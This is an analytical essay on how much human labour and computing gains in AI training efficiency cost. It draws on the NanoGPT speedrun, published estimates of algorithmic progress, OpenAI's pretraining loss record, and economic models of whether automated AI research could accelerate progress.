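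The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how long people would have taken without AI. Active working time also excludes the hours when an agent runs experiments while its user does something else, so the full cost would also include model fees and GPU time. If those rose by more than $540 with the newer model, the improvement would have cost more overall, even though it took 45 per cent less human labour.

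## Whether small-scale costs carry over to frontier training

METR's price of $2,500 for a one per cent gain comes from a model with about 124 million parameters. Leading AI companies train models with thousands of times as many, and the gap in GPU time is wider still. Karpathy's starting program used six GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 45 minutes), and record 82 used 0.18. A hypothetical $100 million run, at $3 per GPU-hour, would use 33 million GPU-hours. The small-scale price carries over to such a run only if a change that saves one per cent on the small model saves about as much on the large one, and if a company can cheaply find out whether it does.

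### Changes that save more at larger scale

Some changes to a training recipe, which researchers call scale-dependent, save a larger share of the computing on a big run than on a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

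The effect follows from the shape of loss curves. As computing grows, loss approaches a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of the number of operations, C. Suppose that this part is aC^(−p) for an old recipe and bC^(−q) for a new one. To match the new recipe, the old one needs C′ operations, where

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

If p and q are equal, the new recipe saves the same factor at every scale. If q is larger, that factor grows with the size of the run.

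In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and co-authors compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in computing. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total gain from all the innovations in the paper exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, to how developers divide computing between a larger model and more text. The other innovations added little and reduced computing needs by about the same factor at every scale.

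The extrapolation to 10²³ operations is very long, since the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷. The two measured savings imply an exponent (q/p − 1) of about 0.42, which gives a factor of about 14,000 at 10²³ operations. An exponent of 0.35 would give about 4,000. The evidence that some gains grow with scale is much better than the evidence for any particular factor.

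Because some gains depend on scale, the speedrun's labour cost per one per cent could be too high or too low for frontier training. If a gain grows with scale, each one per cent takes less labour at the frontier than on the small model. But speedrun contributors have no reason to keep a change that helps only large runs, so the contest doesn't measure the labour needed to find one. For instance, the Yale students' four alternative optimisers needed longer to warm up than the speedrun's short run allows, but a frontier run is long enough for that not to matter.

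### Which speedrun gains transfer

Gundlach then analysed the speedrun itself in 2026, using Claude and Codex to estimate the tokens and operations behind each record. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Doing them faster sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

The factor of 1.1 is a net figure, and it understates how much engineering the contributors did. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), a PyTorch upgrade in 2024 made the speedrun about nine per cent faster, which nearly accounts for the whole factor. Later kernels and upgrades also saved time, so something must have offset those savings. Probably the new optimiser and the more intricate model kept the GPUs less busy, and engineers spent much of their effort recovering the lost speed.

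Gundlach found similar gains on the main track and on the second track, which uses a larger model. Most of the second track's progress came in essentially one step, when contributors scaled up what had worked on the smaller model. A test at 1.5 billion parameters showed similar, though slightly smaller, gains than at 124 million. This is good evidence that many of the changes still help after a twelvefold increase in model size. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger again, and Gundlach saw no speedrun change whose benefit clearly grew with scale.

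Muon is the best example of a change that carried over. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters in total, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model, was trained with a version of Muon. Its developers had to modify the optimiser first, because attention scores grew out of control in large runs. The hours counted for Muon in the speedrun do not include that work.

Other kinds of change are unlikely to transfer:

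- Learning rates, batch sizes and other settings tuned for one model and one length of run. A large model needs its own settings, so the labour has to be repeated.
- Tricks that depend on the target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reaches it.
- Code written for eight H100s in one machine. On a cluster of thousands of GPUs, communication and hardware failures cause different delays.
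- Perhaps the lookup tables behind the largest records. A small network has no room to memorise common phrases, but a large one learns most of them anyway.

Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has himself noted that some of its innovations probably do not scale.

### Estimates of progress per year

Researchers have tried to measure how fast recipes improve in the field as a whole. For years the standard figure was nearly threefold a year, from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law,

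L = c₀ + c₁/P^a + c₂/D^b,

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and c₀ the floor. They then let each parameter and each token become more effective every year, and chose the rates that best fitted published models. The computing needed for a given loss halved about every eight months.

Later work has undermined the interpretation of this figure. Byrnes argues that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction explain most of the measured trend. He uses a thought experiment in which developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their runs. If the larger runs increased the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM tenfold by 2025, the method would show progress of about 39 per cent a year, although nobody had improved the training recipe. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 come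 to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year.

Anson Ho has also revised his view, in the other direction. Writing for Epoch AI, he puts progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This guess covers better data and the later stages of training as well as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that his 2024 method could have overstated growth by as much as ninefold, because it assumed that all developers had equally good recipes at any given time. He also finds his new estimate hard to reconcile with the models, because tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different. He explains the gain by better data and by a few improvements that helped more as training runs got larger.

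In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
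| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and co-authors, at 10²³ operations | Algorithms, extrapolated | 2.2 |
| Gundlach and co-authors, at 10¹⁸ operations | Algorithms, 2012–2023 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach's speedrun analysis | Operations, 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes only | 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, with data | 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.9 |
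| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data and later stages | 10 (2 to 50) |

The speedrun's figure of 1.6 a year depends on the period chosen. Gundlach spread the contest's saving over the seven years since GPT-2, reasoning that contributors were mostly catching up with ideas from that whole period. The contest moved much faster. Even after contributors had adopted the easiest existing ideas, its speed roughly doubled every year from January 2025 to April 2026. Applying the same seven-year calculation to the 6.7-second record of October 2026 gives about 2.4 a year.

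A more important omission for the labour cost is the search for better data, which METR's price does not cover because the speedrun's rules fix the text. Better data produced about two-thirds of the log points in Patel and Han's experiments. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also doubt that efficiency was the main purpose of work on model recipes. Much of that research made larger runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a speedrun on one machine does not measure.

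### Total gains since GPT-2

The two estimates that METR cites for the total gain since 2019, Whitfill's 707-fold in training time and Gundlach's 75-fold in cost, seem to contradict each other. Gundlach's breakdown suggests why. He attributes about a 30-fold gain to the speedrun. Better use of hardware between 2019 and Karpathy's reproduction multiplies that by roughly 2.25, a figure that is uncertain because it depends on old price estimates. Training on better text, and using each passage once instead of many times, multiplies the gain by about ten for the small model. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens, and Karpathy matched its accuracy on a common benchmark with fewer than 10 billion.

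The first two factors multiply to 68 and all three to 675, so the tenfold gap between the published totals is about what one would expect if Whitfill's figure includes the savings on text and Gundlach's does not. The 75 could also come from the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI's largest version cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672, a 75-fold fall. But that comparison includes a roughly tenfold fall in the price of computing and none of the speedrun's progress.

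Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, some 600 times less than OpenAI's original cost of about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. On this split, algorithms and engineering, the kinds of work that the speedrun rewards, improved efficiency about 12-fold in seven years. Dividing all the labour by the full 600-fold fall would credit researchers with savings that came from cheaper hardware.

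### What one per cent is worth

A one per cent gain on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million. If a company could buy that gain for $2,500, it would get back 400 times what it paid. Even if only one in ten small-scale gains carried over to the large model, each one that did would cost $25,000 and return 40 times that amount. A lasting improvement is worth more, because the company can also use it in later runs.

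A company that could keep buying one per cent gains for $2,500 each ought to hire more researchers until the next gain cost almost as much as it was worth. At METR's wage, $1 million pays for about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, for each one per cent gain. Either each gain already costs far more at the frontier than in the speedrun, or companies are short of something other than money, such as suitable people or GPUs for experiments.

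The first possibility does not require extreme assumptions. Suppose a company has 500 researchers who each spend 2,000 hours a year on training, and their recipe improves threefold in that year. That is a gain of 110 log points for a million hours of work, or about 9,100 hours per log point. At $150 an hour, each one per cent gain costs $1.4 million, more than 500 times METR's price. These numbers are invented, but a threefold gain in a year would be fast progress by most of the estimates above.

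### What raises the price at the frontier

The most obvious extra cost is testing at scale. A company cannot repeat a $100 million training run to compare two recipes, so it tests ideas on a series of increasingly large models. Suppose a test run costs $1,000 at the first size, $10,000 at the second and $100,000 at the third, the last being 0.1 per cent of the final budget. The company tests ten ideas at the first size, three at the second and one at the third. With one run of the old recipe at each size for comparison, the computing costs $251,000 for one surviving idea, a hundred times METR's price for the labour.

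Even this estimate is too low, because one run of each recipe cannot reliably detect a one per cent gain. Detecting it takes about 13 runs of each on the speedrun's model. If large runs were equally noisy, the test at the third size alone would cost $2.6 million, more than the gain is worth. Larger runs may be less noisy, but a company would still do better to test small changes in bundles. Ten changes that together save about 10 per cent can be tested with just one run with them and one without, which costs $20,000 per change at the largest size.

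The changes in a bundle can interact. Two changes may remove the same inefficiency, so that together they save little more than either alone. Ten changes form 45 pairs, far too many to test at scale, and the gains from nine good changes can mask the harm from a tenth. In Patel and Han's experiments, however, adding the separate effects of data and model recipes explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a company can probably let one team improve its data while another improves its architecture. Two changes to the same optimiser are much more likely to interfere with each other.

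Some frontier labour brings no measurable gain. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose GPUs run at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the rate drops to 40 per cent. Engineers then bring it back to 60. Their work makes training 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a difference of 41 log points, but the company is no more efficient than before. Speedrun contributors keep the same eight GPUs for years and rarely have to do such repair work. Their engineering gains have a ceiling, though, because no GPU can exceed 100 per cent of its theoretical speed.

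Experiments also take a larger part of the budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Under this model, a company gets the most progress for its money by spending 45 per cent of its research budget on computing, or 82 cents for every dollar of labour. Speedrun contributors spent less than 10 cents. The equation also implies that a researcher with ten times as much computing makes 2.8 times as much progress per hour. A figure for hours per one per cent gain is therefore incomplete without the amount of computing used, and speedrun contributors often had a single rented GPU. The exponents are assumptions, but in any model where researchers need experiments, more computing lets them make more progress per hour.

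A company could still underestimate how many hours its own researchers spend on each gain if it counts gains from scale as gains from research. Davidson describes how a company might measure a year's progress, again with invented numbers. Its 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company trained both recipes at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the new one might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The first gain is 120 log points and the second is 92. The difference comes from the larger run, so a company that divides its researchers' hours by 120 underestimates the hours per log point by about a quarter.

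### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI became the first leading company to publish a long record of its pretraining progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the figures because he wants AI developers to base shared safety standards on this measure.

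In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By these lines, the loss fell by about 0.07 over roughly the first three years and by 0.12 over the next nine months. Steady growth in computing alone cannot explain this, because the loss should then fall more and more slowly as it nears its floor.

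One explanation is that OpenAI suddenly used much more computing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with computing instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from a better recipe and how much from a bigger run. Suppose the loss was 0.5 above its floor and fell by 0.156. If the part above the floor is inversely proportional to computing raised to the power 0.1, the old recipe would have needed 42 times as much computing to achieve the same drop. If the power is 0.2, it would have needed only 6.5 times as much. If OpenAI used four times as much, the new recipe reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 10 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

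A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the default explanation for the bend in METR's chart is a combination of stored-up research and unused computing power. gw faults METR for leaving this explanation out, but does not claim to know that it is right. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then a model known as Spud came around March 2026, close to the bend. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The record fits this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the improvement started with GPT-5.3.

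If the results of two years of research did arrive together, the gain should be spread over the time when people did the work. The fitted lines fall by 0.161 from February 2024 to November 2026, or 0.059 a year. That is still 2.7 times the earlier rate, but not seven times.

Better algorithms and data could also have sped up progress without any backlog. Data is especially hard to rule out because the test measures loss on a company's own codebase. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. A company that raised it would probably get a lower loss on its own codebase even if its models became no better at predicting other text.

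AI systems may have done part of the research. METR, which had seen internal data from Anthropic, has estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. There is no such estimate for OpenAI's loss record.

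Part of the bend might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11 per cent higher loss per token. At a loss of 0.5, the increase would be 0.056, enough to hide almost half of the true progress before 2026. Correcting for it would reduce the sevenfold acceleration to about fourfold. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an illusion.

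The record contains no hours worked, so it cannot be used to calculate a labour cost, whatever caused the bend. The number of research staff is not a simple substitute, because some of them work on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the hours spent on that stage would have to be subtracted from the total.

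The published curve fits three different histories of OpenAI's pretraining work equally well. Suppose that 200 people worked on it full time throughout. They would have spent about 180,000 hours on each drop of 0.01 in the loss before February 2026 and about 26,000 since, so the hours needed would seem to have fallen sevenfold. If the recent drop came from research since early 2024, the same team would have averaged 68,000 hours per 0.01 over that whole period. If the team instead grew sevenfold in February 2026, the hours needed for each 0.01 would not have changed.

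## What the returns imply for automated AI research

If AI systems did a company's research, better software would let the company run more of them on the same chips, and they could then improve the software further. A faster speedrun recipe, by contrast, does not increase the number of people working on the speedrun. Each software improvement would add AI researchers, but it would also leave harder problems. Forecasters want to know the elasticity of returns, r, because it determines which effect is stronger.

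### The threshold at r = 1

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed set of chips can run. In the Jones equation, A grows at the rate θRA^(−β), where R is the amount of research per week. If AI systems do all the research, R is proportional to A. Writing R as cA, with c a constant, gives

growth rate of A = θc × A^(1 − β).

Since r is 1/β, the growth rate rises with A when r is above 1 (β below 1) and falls when r is below 1 (β above 1). Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

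| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 511 years |

Ten doublings improve software roughly a thousandfold. With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good within 21 months. That is impossible, so the equation can hold only until software approaches some limit.

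The derivation makes three strong assumptions: that AI systems do all of the research, that doubling their number doubles the amount of research they do, and that they never run short of computing power for experiments.

### Estimates of r for AI software

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Estimates for language models suggest that training efficiency doubles about every eight months and that the cost of running a model halves in just under four. The first estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the second includes savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for both kinds of efficiency. At two doublings a year, r, the number of software doublings per doubling of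 research effort, is above 1 as long as effort less than quadruples each year. They concluded that software probably improves faster than effort grows.

Davidson and Houlden estimated r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They started from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, then adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
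|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI systems more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining count too (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent methods for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The second step relies heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden asked how many extra AI researchers would be as useful as the added capability from doubling training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and they chose 2. Without this factor, r would be 0.6, below the threshold. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would at first accelerate.

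In their model, even an r of 1.2 implies only a slow acceleration, with each doubling taking about 3 per cent less time than the last. The model also accounts for duplicated work and for the share of progress that depends on computing. As software improves, r falls, dropping below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit.

Most of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial speed-up when research is automated. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and guess that software would then improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from two to 32. On these assumptions, they give a probability of about 60 per cent that one year would bring more than three years of AI progress, and about 20 per cent that it would bring more than ten.

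OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022 suggests a lower r. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field improved roughly threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third, the total input grew 3.2-fold a year, and r is

ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95.

If the company then automated its research without buying more chips, only the labour third would grow, and the effective r would be about 0.3. This estimate is biased because OpenAI also used ideas from universities and other companies. If research effort there grew more slowly than at OpenAI, the true r is higher. The estimate also omits the adjustment for capability that doubled Davidson and Houlden's figure.

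### Thomas Kwa and his critics

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, brought the speedrun into this debate in an online discussion, as evidence about returns to research. By then, contributors had made 53 improvements and sped up training 23.5-fold. One critic replied that a 23.5-fold gain would count as a major explosion if it came quickly enough. Kwa agreed, but argued that, judging by the speedrun, such a jump is likely only if AI systems do research exponentially faster than people do now.

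How much faster depends on r. For another 23.5-fold speedup, cumulative effort would have to grow as follows:

- about 390-fold if r is 0.53, the value from a power law through METR's two totals
- 67-fold if r is 0.75
- 23.5-fold if r is 1
- about fourfold if each one per cent gain keeps taking 16 hours, which comes to roughly 5,000 more hours

Critics also objected that the speedrun covers only a small part of frontier training, which should run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa answered that it covers nearly everything in a training run except scale and data. He thought current methods might still improve about 100-fold if gains like the speedrun's early ones were available at the frontier. He doubted that they were, because the speedrun began with a 300-line program that its author wrote to be readable, not fast.

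His other evidence was that frontier AI companies have needed about three times as much labour and five times as much computing each year to triple their efficiency. If returns were strongly better than linear, small increases in both would have been enough. The figures for labour alone give an r of 1. If labour and computing matter equally, the combined input grows 3.9-fold a year and r is 0.8.

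The most important reply was that rapid progress does not require r to be above 1. Software can improve very fast for a while, even if each doubling takes longer than the last, if the first doublings are short enough. Kwa conceded he had been imprecise and suggested 0.75 as a more useful threshold for very fast progress.

Davidson and Houlden's assumptions show how strong this reply is. Software doubled every three months before automation in their model, so an eightfold acceleration makes the first doubling take 11 days. If r is 0.75, each doubling then takes 7 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about five months. If r is 0.53, they take ten months. Without automation they would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. (These figures ignore any limit on how good software can get.)

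The reply fails if r is much lower. In Forethought's model, r counts only the contribution of labour, which Forethought puts at half of the total. Halving 0.53 for that reason gives 0.27, and ten doublings would then take almost 13 years.

METR's finding that each further gain took about the same amount of labour does not settle the matter against Kwa. A β of zero, or even the highest value the data allow, about 1, means that r is at least 1. But counting effort from the start of the contest gives an r of 0.53 for the same hours, and the data cover only one doubling, while these forecasts cover ten or more.

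The speedrun's r is also too high for this purpose, because an automated company that got far ahead of everyone else could not rely on outside research as much as the contributors did. But the contest measures only faster training, while Davidson and Houlden also count the benefit of more capable researchers. Their factor of 2 would raise even an r of 0.53 to 1.06. Needing the same labour for each further percentage gain over one doubling is weak evidence for acceleration, and weaker still if experiments limit how much extra labour can achieve.

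### Whether experiments are the limit

If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might wait for GPUs to test their ideas on. They might instead plan better experiments, run them on smaller models and find bugs before wasting a run.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far labour can replace computing by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing to labour when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarcer one limits research.

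Suppose that labour grows 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, while computing stays fixed, and that the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Growth in total research input |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first specification uses labour and the raw amount of research computing as inputs. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labour can readily replace computing.

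The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing used for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

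Neither result is reliable. The data don't directly measure research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed at any company, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The first specification has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the specification were correct.

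The two values of σ lead to different conditions for an explosion. If labour and computing are substitutes, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If they are complements, the fixed supply of computing soon limits the research input, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning each further gain takes less work than the last. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, since people could then have set off an explosion without automated researchers. Under this second condition, METR's constant effort per gain would not be enough for an explosion even if it lasted. With β at zero and experiments limiting progress, software would improve at a constant percentage rate, which only more chips could raise.

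One of the two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed said that a lack of ideas, not computing, had limited the work. This is unsurprising in a contest where a full-size experiment costs less than a dollar. Each interviewee spent enough on computing to pay for roughly 4,000 runs at $3 per GPU-hour. A company whose research computing is a third of its training computing does not have enough for even one full-size run. The contributor's remark is therefore good evidence about small models but very weak evidence about large ones.

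How much a company can learn from small experiments matters more. If it can predict the result of a full run from a run a thousandth of the size, a third of the training budget pays for 333 useful experiments instead of a third of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the size ratio between small and full runs does not affect the conditions for an intelligence explosion if it stays fixed, but automated researchers would loosen the compute limit if they kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

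Eth and Davidson expect better software to help somewhat, because a more efficient training recipe also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that this does not help if the company uses the gain to train a more capable frontier model, since the experiments then have to grow along with the model. A company that held its models at a fixed level of capability could run twice as many experiments after each doubling of efficiency, but its AI researchers would not become more capable.

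Researchers seem to think that computing matters less than the second specification implies. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, they expected their progress to be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the computing. Equivalently, ten times as much computing would make them 1.7 times as fast, compared with 2.8 times in the model Tadepalli used. But the question concerned a change in one person's budget, and the answers may not hold for a workforce hundreds of times as large.

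### The economics of recursive self-improvement

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham returned to the question with seven other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a game for exploring the paper's model, the economists belong to a new group, the Elasticity Institute. Whitfill and Cunningham summarised the work in a note for METR (2026).

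Whitfill and Cunningham ask whether the feedback from AI into AI research is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. Some use it for any contribution that AI makes to better AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that needs no people.

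Their model breaks the feedback into effects that can be estimated separately. They consider the most uncertain effect to be how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. The speedrun's r relates to a different part of the loop, the rate at which research effort turns into better algorithms, so even a precise value of r would leave the strength of the whole loop unknown.

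An acceleration could fade because of shortages of data, experiments, or computing power for training or running models, or because AI systems became better specifically at algorithms or at R&D. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their parameter values as a very loose first draft and list data that AI companies could release to improve them.

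### Agent spending inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) put the median use of coding agents in its research organisation in mid-August at more than $600 a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. In November, OpenAI published a second report, which compares agent use with the cost of human labour. Udinmwen's article on that report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), put the highest spending at $23,000 a day.

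At METR's wage of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human research costs $1,200.

| OpenAI researcher | Agent use per day | Multiple of a $1,200 working day |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | 0.5 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | 5.8 |
| Highest reported, November | $23,000 | 19 |

OpenAI's researchers almost certainly earn more than METR's junior wage, and the company pays less for its own models than customers do. Both would lower these multiples. But the August figures soon went out of date. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that total agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about once a month. If the median grew at the same rate, it passed the $1,200 cost of the human's day in mid-September and reached about four times that, $4,800, by mid-November.

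Agents' combined running time was below the hours of human labour until June, but by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, people and agents together would have supplied about four times the research labour of people alone. An agent's hour is probably worth much less on average. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

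The second report describes similarly uneven abilities. According to Udinmwen, agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs and completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Such gaps weaken the feedback. If agents did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only five times as fast, and better agents would not speed it up further until they could do some of the remaining 20 per cent. The threshold at r = 1 applies once AI systems do essentially all the work.

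OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this coincided with greater use of agents and a large increase in available computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate these two inputs, but that can't be done with OpenAI's figures.

That month, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers used the freed GPUs for other models, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than GPUs to run them on. This fits OpenAI's expectation that computing may limit progress more as agents remove other bottlenecks, although it does not show how useful the substitute experiments were.
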